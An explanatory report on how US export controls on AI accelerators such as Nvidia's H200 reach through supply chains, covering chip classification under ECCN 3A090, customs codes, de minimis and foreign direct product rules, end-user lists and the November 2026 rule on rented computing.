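# How far export controls on AI chips reach through supply chains to military use

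## The chain from raw material to military AI, and the controls on it

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign buyers. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to sales of AI accelerators (or AI chips) to Chinese buyers. These processors do the parallel arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules. It justifies them chiefly as a way to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

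An accelerator sits in the middle of a long supply chain. Its makers need materials, machines and memory to produce it. Somebody then has to put it in a server, install the server in a data centre, train a model there and build the model into something an army can use. One way to describe an input's position in the chain is by its tier, the number of production steps between it and the military's purchase. Whatever the military buys itself is tier 0. An accelerator's tier therefore depends on what the military buys. If an army buys a targeting system with a trained model inside, the accelerator that trained the model is at about tier 4, behind the model, the data centre and the server. If it buys a server for its own computer room, the accelerator in that server is at tier 1.

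### One accelerator, tier by tier

The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is a good example because much of the argument over US policy in 2026 was about it. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States, but other companies manufacture it.

The chain starts with very pure silicon wafers (the thin discs on which factories build chips), light-sensitive coatings, gases and metals. Japanese companies lead in wafers and coatings. China dominates the refining of several minor metals, including gallium, that the wider electronics industry needs.

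Chip-making equipment means the machines that turn a wafer into chips. Lithography tools print tiny patterns on the wafer with light, deposition tools add thin layers of material, and etching tools cut material away. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, while America's Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron are among the leaders in the other tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, the Dutch government's own controls have barred ASML since 2019 from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. In 2023 the government extended the ban to the best machines of the previous generation. Factories don't use up equipment as they do the other inputs, so a ban on new machines doesn't stop them from running the ones they already have.

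The factory repeats the printing, layering and etching many times until the wafer carries finished circuits, then cuts it into dies, each a single piece of silicon with a circuit on it. The H200's logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, holds about 80 billion transistors. TSMC of Taiwan makes it, along with the logic dies for most other leading accelerators.

A logic die spends much of its time waiting for data unless memory supplies it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies mounted right beside the logic die, supplies data at high speed. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead the HBM market, followed by America's Micron. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes HBM as critical to both training (fitting a model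 to data) and inference (running the trained model) at scale.

Packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks on a shared, densely wired base to complete the accelerator. Taiwan leads this step too. Packaging can delay the whole chain. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an S&P Global finding that factory capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep pace with demand for AI.

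A server then combines accelerators, often eight in the case of the H200, with ordinary processors, storage and networking. Taiwanese contract manufacturers build a large share of the world's AI servers, many of them for American brands. The data centre adds electricity, cooling and the connections that let thousands of chips work on one job. The United States leads in data centres by a wide margin. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that ABC News reports, and the agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026.

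From here on the product is intangible. A data centre sells computing time, which a customer can use from another continent. Training uses that time to produce a model, which is in effect a very large file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. American companies lead in trained models, and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals. The last stage is the military system, which connects a model to sensors, maps, weapons or a headquarters staff. The United States and China invest the most in these systems, but any competent armed force can try to build one.

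Nearly everything on this list is dual-use. The same H200 can be used without modification to recommend products, predict the shape of a protein or sort satellite photographs of an airfield.

### The stated reason for the controls

The present policy has targeted both the sale of chips and the means of making them since it began in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which began the policy, announced restrictions on China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications".

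Two years later the Bureau of Industry and Security set out the same pair as formal objectives: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. Officials listed the uses they feared. They wrote of rapid response on the battlefield, of easier development of cyberweapons and of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of face and voice recognition as a means of repression. They also pointed to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into military programmes, as a significant risk in itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest rule, adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Since an executive order renamed the field, US documents write "super intelligence", or SI,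 where older ones have "artificial intelligence".)

These claims about the risk of what advanced models could do for an army are plausible. But they don't establish how much computing an army needs or whether that computing has to come from chips like the H200, and the case for controlling the chip depends on both.

### The controls since 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 required licences to send advanced chips, and equipment to make them, to China. The rules defined "advanced" by performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed products to fall just below those thresholds. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the thresholds to catch those products. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to companies operating outside China but headquartered there, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. Officials again gave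 the PLA's modernisation as the reason in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended controls further up the chain to HBM, 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

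Policy on sales to China itself turned in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By then the chip was well behind Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a formal policy on 15 January 2026. Previously BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that refusal was the default. It now decides case by case for chips that stay under two ceilings:

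- total processing performance below 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the bit length of the numbers it handles;
- memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 scores about 15,800 on the first measure and 4,800 on the second, well below both ceilings. AMD's MI325X, a rival American chip, is only just below the first ceiling.

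Exports must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The exporter must also certify that no control on military users or uses forbids the deal, show that the buyer screens its own customers, and name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Many of these conditions protect American supply and have little to do with the PLA. Those that concern military use depend heavily on reports from the exporter and its Chinese customer, although BIS has promised routine checks.

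The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they must first be imported into the United States, where they are subject to a 25% tariff. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq (2026), the tariff essentially implements Trump's earlier statement that a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales to China would go to the US government.

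The number of chips shipped under the policy is less certain than the number BIS approved. Reuters reported licensing data from a congressional committee showing approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing also restricts H200 imports to push its technology companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia, the policy's most prominent user, did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company's finance chief told analysts on 17 November that those shipments had stopped,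 but gave no reason. The licensing policy is still in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that Chinese-owned companies still need a licence wherever they are. This requirement dates from November 2023, when the rules of that October took effect. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it into a new worldwide requirement, so when BIS declined to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too.

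Chinese companies could still rent computing time abroad. A data centre in Singapore not owned by a Chinese company could buy accelerators without a licence and sell computing time to customers in China. Reuters reports that such data centres proliferated while the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved. In response, the rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or use that its licence doesn't cover.

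As of 5 December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page listed no later rule. Congress may soon tighten the controls further through three bills that are not yet law. After a Senate hearing on 3 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would, for at least 18 months, bar sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The Match Act would restrict more chip-making equipment, including what Dutch and Japanese companies sell, and the Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips.

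### Upstream and downstream

Over four years the controls have spread from the accelerator upstream to memory and chipmaking machines, and downstream to rented computing. They have spread because the target of a control on a single link can look for a way around it through the links on either side.

Upstream, China is already part of the way to making its own AI chips from inputs that remain on sale. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, though slowly and with a lot of waste. For policy, whether China can make such a chip at all therefore matters less than how many it can make, how good they are and what they cost. Each finished accelerator depends on chipmaking machines, a working logic die, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one limits how many China can produce.

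Further down the chain, the PLA might benefit from a chip without buying it. It might rent computing time through a company with no visible military ties, or buy software from a civilian firm that legally holds accelerators and trained its model on them. It might also download a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which involves no export of hardware. The PLA would still need processors to run that model, but running a model takes far less computing than training it, and a small enough model will run on chips that don't require an export licence.

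## How goods are classified as dual-use

The exporter is the first to check whether a licence rule covers a shipment, by looking for the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code for the technical control that applies to it. The customs declaration for the same goods uses a different code, from the Harmonized System (HS), which customs services worldwide use to charge tariffs and count trade. The two codes do not correspond closely, which makes it harder for officers to find smuggled chips and for economists to measure how much trade is in goods with military uses.

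### Two codes for the same chip

In the ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Software entries have a D instead of the A, and entries for technical knowledge have an E. A technical description follows the number, often with numerical limits. The entry does not cover a chip that falls short of the limits, even if it looks identical to one that meets them.

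The digits of an HS code describe a narrower category of goods as they go from left to right. Chapter 85 covers electrical equipment, 8542 covers integrated circuits and 8542.31 covers processors and controllers. Governments can add their own digits after the sixth, but the six common digits don't indicate a chip's speed. As bare components, a data-centre processor and the controller in a washing machine share the code 8542.31. If the data-centre processor is shipped inside a server, it crosses the border under chapter 84, which covers computers and other machinery.

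Governments negotiate most dual-use entries together, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods and technology. Other groups cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) describes Wassenaar as a more lenient successor to CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee on exports to the communist bloc. Wassenaar's main purpose is to make national controls transparent. Members agree on the lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. American and European codes largely follow the Wassenaar lists, so a US exporter and a German exporter of the same machine tool will often find it under the same number.

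Wassenaar's technical limits need regular revision. In December 2005 the members replaced their formula for computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the new formula into US law the following April. But the United States wrote entry 3A090 on its own in 2022, without waiting for Wassenaar, which includes Russia and decides by consensus.

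### What counts as an advanced chip

3A090 scores a chip on two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed the maker advertises. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

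Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which corrects for chips working faster on shorter numbers. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters add up the scores of all the processing units on the chip, and must leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

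The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with the three-dimensional transistors made in advanced factories. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, each under the TPP limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090 around these two measures.

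A chip falls under 3A090 if it passes any one of four tests:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Even this technical entry depends partly on use, because it excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers don't design or market for data centres. This exempts most gaming hardware. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory.

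A contract factory may not know how fast its customer's chip will be. BIS therefore makes factories presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a unless they have specific evidence that it doesn't, such as a data sheet from a BIS-approved designer.

Servers have their own entry, 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain a 3A090 chip. A server with eight accelerators falls under it because of the performance of a single chip, so the performance of all eight doesn't need to be added up. The 2023 rule also added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs to cover products that contain such a chip but belong elsewhere on the list, such as network equipment with strong encryption. For a time the list also had an entry for the weights of trained models, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule introduced and BIS removed in November 2026.

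### Scoring the H200

Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but that includes the gain from skipping zeros. Without that gain, the figure is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Dividing TPP by the area of the logic die, about 814 square millimetres, gives a performance density of 19.4.

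The H200 therefore scores more than three times the threshold on both tests for 3A090.a, and meeting either one would be enough to classify it there. Its score is below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China only because skipped zeros are ignored. At the advertised speed, it would score 31,664. Being under that ceiling doesn't remove the H200 from 3A090.a.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, shows how closely a company can design a chip to a threshold. It performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The TPP is 32 points too low for the first 3A090.b test and the density is too low for the second, so 3A090 does not cover the chip.

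Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that recent policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios are consistent with comparing a best Nvidia chip of about 56,000 TPP (total processing performance) with the H20 before the changes and the H200 after them. If that is the comparison, the estimate counts the H200 as uncontrolled even though the US government can still refuse any particular sale.

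### From the control list to the customs code

Customs officers see a product's HS code but not its TPP score. The EU therefore publishes correlation tables that match customs codes with entries on its dual-use list. An exporter who declares a customs code that appears in the tables must check whether the goods need a licence, and must add either X002 to the declaration for a controlled item or Y901 for one that isn't controlled.

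One kind of error the tables make is flagging harmless goods, because a match applies to everything under a customs code. If a port handles 10,000 consignments of processors a year under 8542.31, and 20 of them contain chips that need a licence, the table flags all 10,000.

Customs codes also miss controlled goods. An item on the control list may fall under a customs code that nobody has matched to it. The exporter still needs a licence, because the law goes by the item's technical description, but nothing on the customs form prompts a check. A smuggler can also give a false customs code, or enter Y901, which declares that the goods are not on the EU dual-use list.

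For customs work, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to reduce misses. A false alarm usually means one more form entry for an honest exporter, while a miss may let a controlled chip reach a buyer the controls are meant to stop. But more matching would not make the tables precise. *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists* (Chatelus and Heine, 2016) attributes their limits to differences between customs codes and control lists in scope, philosophy, content and objectives. An article in WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine, calls the tables "inexact" and "static" and considers them insufficient for screening, even alongside checks on the companies involved. It proposes training software on governments' records of past transactions to pick out unusual shipments. That might catch some false declarations that a table can't, though a careful smuggler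 would try to make a shipment look ordinary.

### How much trade the lists cover

The EU tables are very useful for research because they link control lists to trade statistics. Alekseev and Lin count a good as dual-use if its six-digit HS code appears in the tables. By that definition, the 2018 list covered 36.3% of world trade between 2015 and 2019. Electrical equipment and machinery account for more than 20 percentage points of this. Optical instruments, aerospace and mineral fuels add about 2 points each, and plastics, organic chemicals and other chemical products add about 1 point each.

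The 36.3% figure counts the full value of trade under each code, including goods such as washing-machine controllers, so it is not the share of world trade that goes to armed forces. Some of the codes are for materials such as steel and graphite, which go mostly to civilian uses, as Alekseev and Lin note. For comparison, the world's military spending is only about 2.5% of its output, and a good part of that is pay. The figure also leaves out arms, tanks and warships, because they are on separate munitions lists. To estimate how much of each good an army uses, Alekseev and Lin build a different measure from data on what industries and the military buy.

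As the lists grew between 2007 and 2023, the number of codes in the tables rose from about 600 to about 1,200, out of 5,205, and the share of world trade they cover rose from 25% to 45%. Alekseev and Lin apply the same 2015–2019 trade figures to every year's list, so the increase in share doesn't come from growth in the chip trade. The increase in the number of codes is a little less certain. Customs services revise the HS every few years, and to compare the lists, Alekseev and Lin translated newer codes back into the 2012 edition, where one new code can correspond to several old ones. They report that the count is lower without this translation.

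Most of the growth came in two jumps. In 2015, after Russia's first attack on Ukraine, an EU review added industrial machinery. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion, the list grew to include ordinary products such as air conditioners and refrigerators. The timing suggests that governments accept more false alarms when they feel less safe, although two jumps are not much evidence.

### Why lists concentrate on the middle of the chain

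Dual-use goods are overwhelmingly intermediate inputs, which companies buy to make something else. To see where these goods sit in the supply chain, Alekseev and Lin matched HS codes to American industries and calculated what share of each industry's sales goes to other industries. Goods from industries in the middle of that range are the most likely to be on the dual-use list, while goods from either end are mostly absent.

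At the downstream end of a supply chain, the customer is usually obvious. Carmakers and drug companies sell mostly to households, so there is little to control. Missile and tank makers sell mostly to the military, and the munitions lists cover their products. Semiconductors and plastics are further up the chain, and both households and the military depend on them.

Industries such as logging and industrial sand mining are at the upstream end of supply chains. Their products reach armies through many intermediate steps, but almost everybody else uses them as well. A licence requirement for sand would burden a huge number of harmless buyers but barely hinder an army, which needs a tiny fraction of the supply and could easily find another seller.

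Some raw materials are on control lists, because control depends on who wants a material and how easily they can find more. In 1076 China's Song court banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder, to two neighbouring states. The mix of civilian and military buyers can also change. At a 2018 conference, BIS officials were unsure whether carbon fibre, whose civilian uses had multiplied, should still be controlled.

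### Control by list and control by use

With a list, an exporter can often tell from a data sheet whether a chip is controlled, and two exporters of the same chip should get the same answer. But designers can also see what performance limit to stay under. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it would need one. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The chip's score hadn't changed, so the government based its decision on where the chip might go.

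A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods if they are going to a forbidden use or user. Under Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, exporters need authorisation for unlisted goods once the authorities inform them that the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Catch-all controls can cover goods such as the $500 camera drones that Ukrainian forces have used in trench warfare. It would be hard to set a performance limit that covered these drones without also covering a lot of ordinary electronics. But catch-all controls work only if somebody knows, or can find out, what the buyer intends.

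Many American rules combine the two approaches. The rule that BIS wrote for China in 2007 applied a military end-use test to a fixed set of products. The November 2026 rule on rented computing does something similar with 3A090 and 4A090 items. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS can also impose the requirement by notifying them of a risk. At 15,832 each, 12 million TPP is about 758 H200s. (TechCrunch's estimate, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports it, is about 750.)

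A chip normally keeps the same ECCN for life, but its use can change quickly, so the same rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs permission from BIS.

The rule exempts computing that serves only to recommend products or content. A thousand H200s that rank shoes for a Chinese online shop can therefore be exempt from this licence requirement, but the same chips need a licence if they train a language model for that company. A performance score can't distinguish these uses, so BIS has to rely on what data centres find out about their customers, and on exporters to ask the data centres for that information. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's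 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

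## How far the law follows a controlled part into other products

US law still controls some parts after they are built into other products. If the licence requirement ended with the first sale, a buyer in a third country could build the controlled part into its own product and sell that to anybody. Since November 2026, the law has also covered the computing time on AI chips that data centres rent out.

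An item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations if the US Bureau of Industry and Security has authority over it, but it needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for that item, destination, user or use. Goods of US origin stay subject to the regulations wherever they go. Foreign-made goods are subject only if they have certain ties to the United States, which *Part 734* of the regulations sets out.

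### Counting the American parts

One such tie is controlled US parts, which under the de minimis rule usually count only if they make up more than a set share of the finished product's value. Suppose a company outside the United States builds a server worth $400,000. The server has no AI accelerators, but controlled US parts make up $60,000 of its value, or 15%.

| Level | Where it applies | The server at 15% |
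|---|---|---|
| 25% | most destinations, including China | outside the regulations |
| 10% | a few embargoed countries, such as Iran | subject to the regulations |
| 0% | certain sensitive parts and products | subject if it falls in one of these categories |

To work out the controlled share, the exporter needs the origin, price and ECCN of every American part, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* (2025) explains. A part counts as controlled only if shipping it alone to the same destination would require a licence. The same server can therefore have a larger controlled share when exported to Iran than to China.

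The share also depends on the price of everything else in the product. If the maker put the same $60,000 of parts into a $200,000 server, the share would be 30% and a sale to China would be subject to the regulations. In a $2 million radar system, the share would be 3%, below even the 10% level. The parts would perform the same function in all three products, so the percentage is a poor guide to their military value.

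An exporter may not know where all the components in its product came from. For example, a server maker may buy finished boards from a subcontractor who doesn't disclose their origin. If a product is below the level and has no other tie to the United States, the regulations don't cover it. Its foreign maker could knowingly sell it to the PLA without breaking the US rules on goods, although the maker's own government might object.

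BIS has set the level at zero where it considers this risk too great. These cases include some fast computers with certain US chips, and some chip-making machines that contain a controlled US chip and are going to an arms-embargoed country, such as China. One zero level, for a type of lithography machine used to make advanced chips, doesn't apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024.

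### Products made with American technology

The de minimis rule is poorly suited to an H200, whose dies and memory come from factories in Asia. The foreign direct product rule depends on how a company makes something, so it can cover goods with no American parts. A direct product is the immediate product of a technology or piece of software, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The rule also covers a foreign factory's output if a machine essential to production, including a testing machine, is the direct product of specified US technology.

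TSMC makes the H200's logic die with machines built on American technology, which satisfies the production test. The finished chip falls under 3A090, one of the entries that the advanced computing version of the rule covers. That version applies to destinations worldwide, so the chip is subject to the regulations as soon as TSMC makes it. An ordinary German buyer still needs no licence, but a Chinese buyer needs one.

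BIS has written about ten versions of the rule for different products, countries and buyers. Some names on the Entity List carry a footnote that extends the rule to much more ordinary goods. One such footnote covers a foreign-made item if the seller knows that the listed company will buy it, or that it will go into anything the company makes or orders. Another version covers items that the seller knows will be used to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. Since December 2024, some chip-making machines have fallen under the rule merely because they contain a chip from a factory that uses American tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that effectively every chip on earth fits that description.

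To apply the rule, a seller has to know how a factory it may never have visited makes its products. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign, but doesn't treat it as enough on its own. CSIS cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 or more times, and an exporter has to rely on other companies' reports for most of those crossings.

The government expanded the rule to close a gap. Before October 2022, CSIS reports, Chinese firms obtained controlled American machines and spare parts without a licence through partners based elsewhere. But CSIS found no US ally with a meaningful equivalent of the rule, so a Dutch or Taiwanese company may have to follow American law on a sale that its own government allows. The more that company needs American technology and customers, the more reason it has to comply.

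The word "immediate" also sets a limit, so a car designed on an H200 server is not a direct product of the chip or of the technology behind it.

### When one chip is enough

BIS controls servers that contain AI chips by listing them, whatever share of the server's value the chips make up. The entry for these servers, 4A090, at first missed those with strong encryption. It covered only computers "not elsewhere specified", as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes, and encryption servers already had their own entry. The ".z" paragraphs closed this gap. For example, an encryption server with one 3A090 chip falls under 5A002.z, where the foreign direct product rule covers it.

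For these entries, a seller mostly needs a parts list, which is much easier to get than a factory's history. The chip also remains controlled when it is put into a product that has no ".z" paragraph. The National Law Review notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip stays subject to the regulations inside a foreign-made board, server or other item.

This is close to how the United States treats munitions, which the State Department controls under separate regulations. Under the "see-through" rule, an American defence article stays under control after a foreign company builds it into something else, whatever its share of the value. The owner of a $40 million foreign aircraft containing a $2,000 American missile part needs State Department approval to resell the aircraft. The owner doesn't have to calculate the part's share of the value or guess at the next buyer's intentions, but does have to know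 that the part is there.

The "600 series", a set of less sensitive military items controlled by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), falls between the two systems. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* set a de minimis level for most of these items of 0% for arms-embargoed countries and 25% for everywhere else. The same aircraft part can therefore bring a foreign product under US control if the product is going to China but not if it is going to Brazil.

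### Military uses and military users

Other rules depend on what a buyer will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) collects them, with separate restrictions for nuclear uses, rockets and drones, and chemical and biological weapons. Section 744.21, the rule on conventional forces, defines military end use broadly. It covers putting an item into a weapon and anything that supports the operation, repair, development or production of military items. A military end user can be an army, a police force, an intelligence service or a company whose work is intended to support military end uses.

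A Chinese software firm that builds targeting systems could be a military end user even if it is privately owned, but the military end-user rule applies only if the exporter knows about that work. Suppose an exporter sells processors to a distributor in Shenzhen, which sells them to a software firm that wins its first PLA contract a year later. The exporter had no military use to discover at the time of its sale. For China, the rule also covers only a fixed set of products, though advanced chips need a licence regardless of this rule.

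BIS names some buyers in advance on the Entity List and a separate Military End-User List. Some companies have got round these lists by trading through affiliates with other names, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Previously, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the lists to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, the business would face the same licence requirements as they do.

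BIS suspended this Affiliates Rule six weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now an unlisted subsidiary can still buy many goods that its parent can't. While the rule was in force, an exporter who couldn't establish who owned a buyer had to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that nobody could comply without tracing foreign buyers to their ultimate owners. Tracing owners is a heavy burden on somebody selling ordinary pumps or cables, but without it a listed company can cheaply avoid the restriction by registering a new business.

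### The November 2026 rule

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips had three ways to get their computing power. It could rent computing time abroad, have somebody divert chips through a third country, or design a chip itself and order it from a foreign factory. The November 2026 rule has a measure against each.

The limit of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s, applies to the computing that a data centre abroad rents to restricted customers, whatever the data centre's size. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia.

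Splitting the chips between sites doesn't necessarily keep a customer under the limit. A data centre with 500 H200s provides about 7.9 million TPP, but if two such centres share workloads as one system, BIS counts them together at 15.8 million. TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't count. Renting 800 H200s for a day exceeds the limit, but renting 700 for a year doesn't, even though it provides over 300 times as much computing. A customer could therefore do a good deal of training below the limit by renting for longer.

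BIS also applies an older test, which has no minimum size. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's view is that this includes shipping them to a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. A Chinese firm that rents 400 of the 600 H200s in a data centre meets the older test because its share is two-thirds, even though its 6.3 million TPP is well below the new limit.

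The rule also removes the de minimis threshold for these uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the result a "see-through" provision, like the one for munitions. A company that resells a foreign-made server can't rely on the low value of the American items inside if it knows a data centre will use them to exceed the limit.

The customer checks that exporters collect from a data centre must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. BIS asks about ownership because Chinese companies could otherwise avoid the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Sellers who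 don't need a licence must still warn recipients that a later change of use might require one. These requirements are a lot to ask of a server dealer, who may have no contract with the data centre's customers and no way to see what they run.

The headquarters test, which BIS reaffirmed in its May 2026 guidance, is simple in ordinary cases. The Munich office of a company based in Hangzhou needs a licence for H200s, even though a German company in the same city doesn't. The test is harder to apply to a company that moves its headquarters to Singapore while its Chinese founders keep control. Jones Day treat ownership or control from China as enough to trigger the new requirement. Holland & Knight say more cautiously that BIS "appears" to include control in the meaning of ultimate parent.

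The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, how many and what kind. BIS can add other countries, and it threatens trade measures against governments that tolerate evasion. BIS still can't tell from a licence what happens to a chip after delivery, and smugglers can switch to a country outside these five.

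**Foreign factories.** The presumption that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a dates from January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security said companies had asked for clearer procedures for checking orders. Until November 2026, certain factories and packagers could overcome the presumption by vouching for the finished chip's characteristics.

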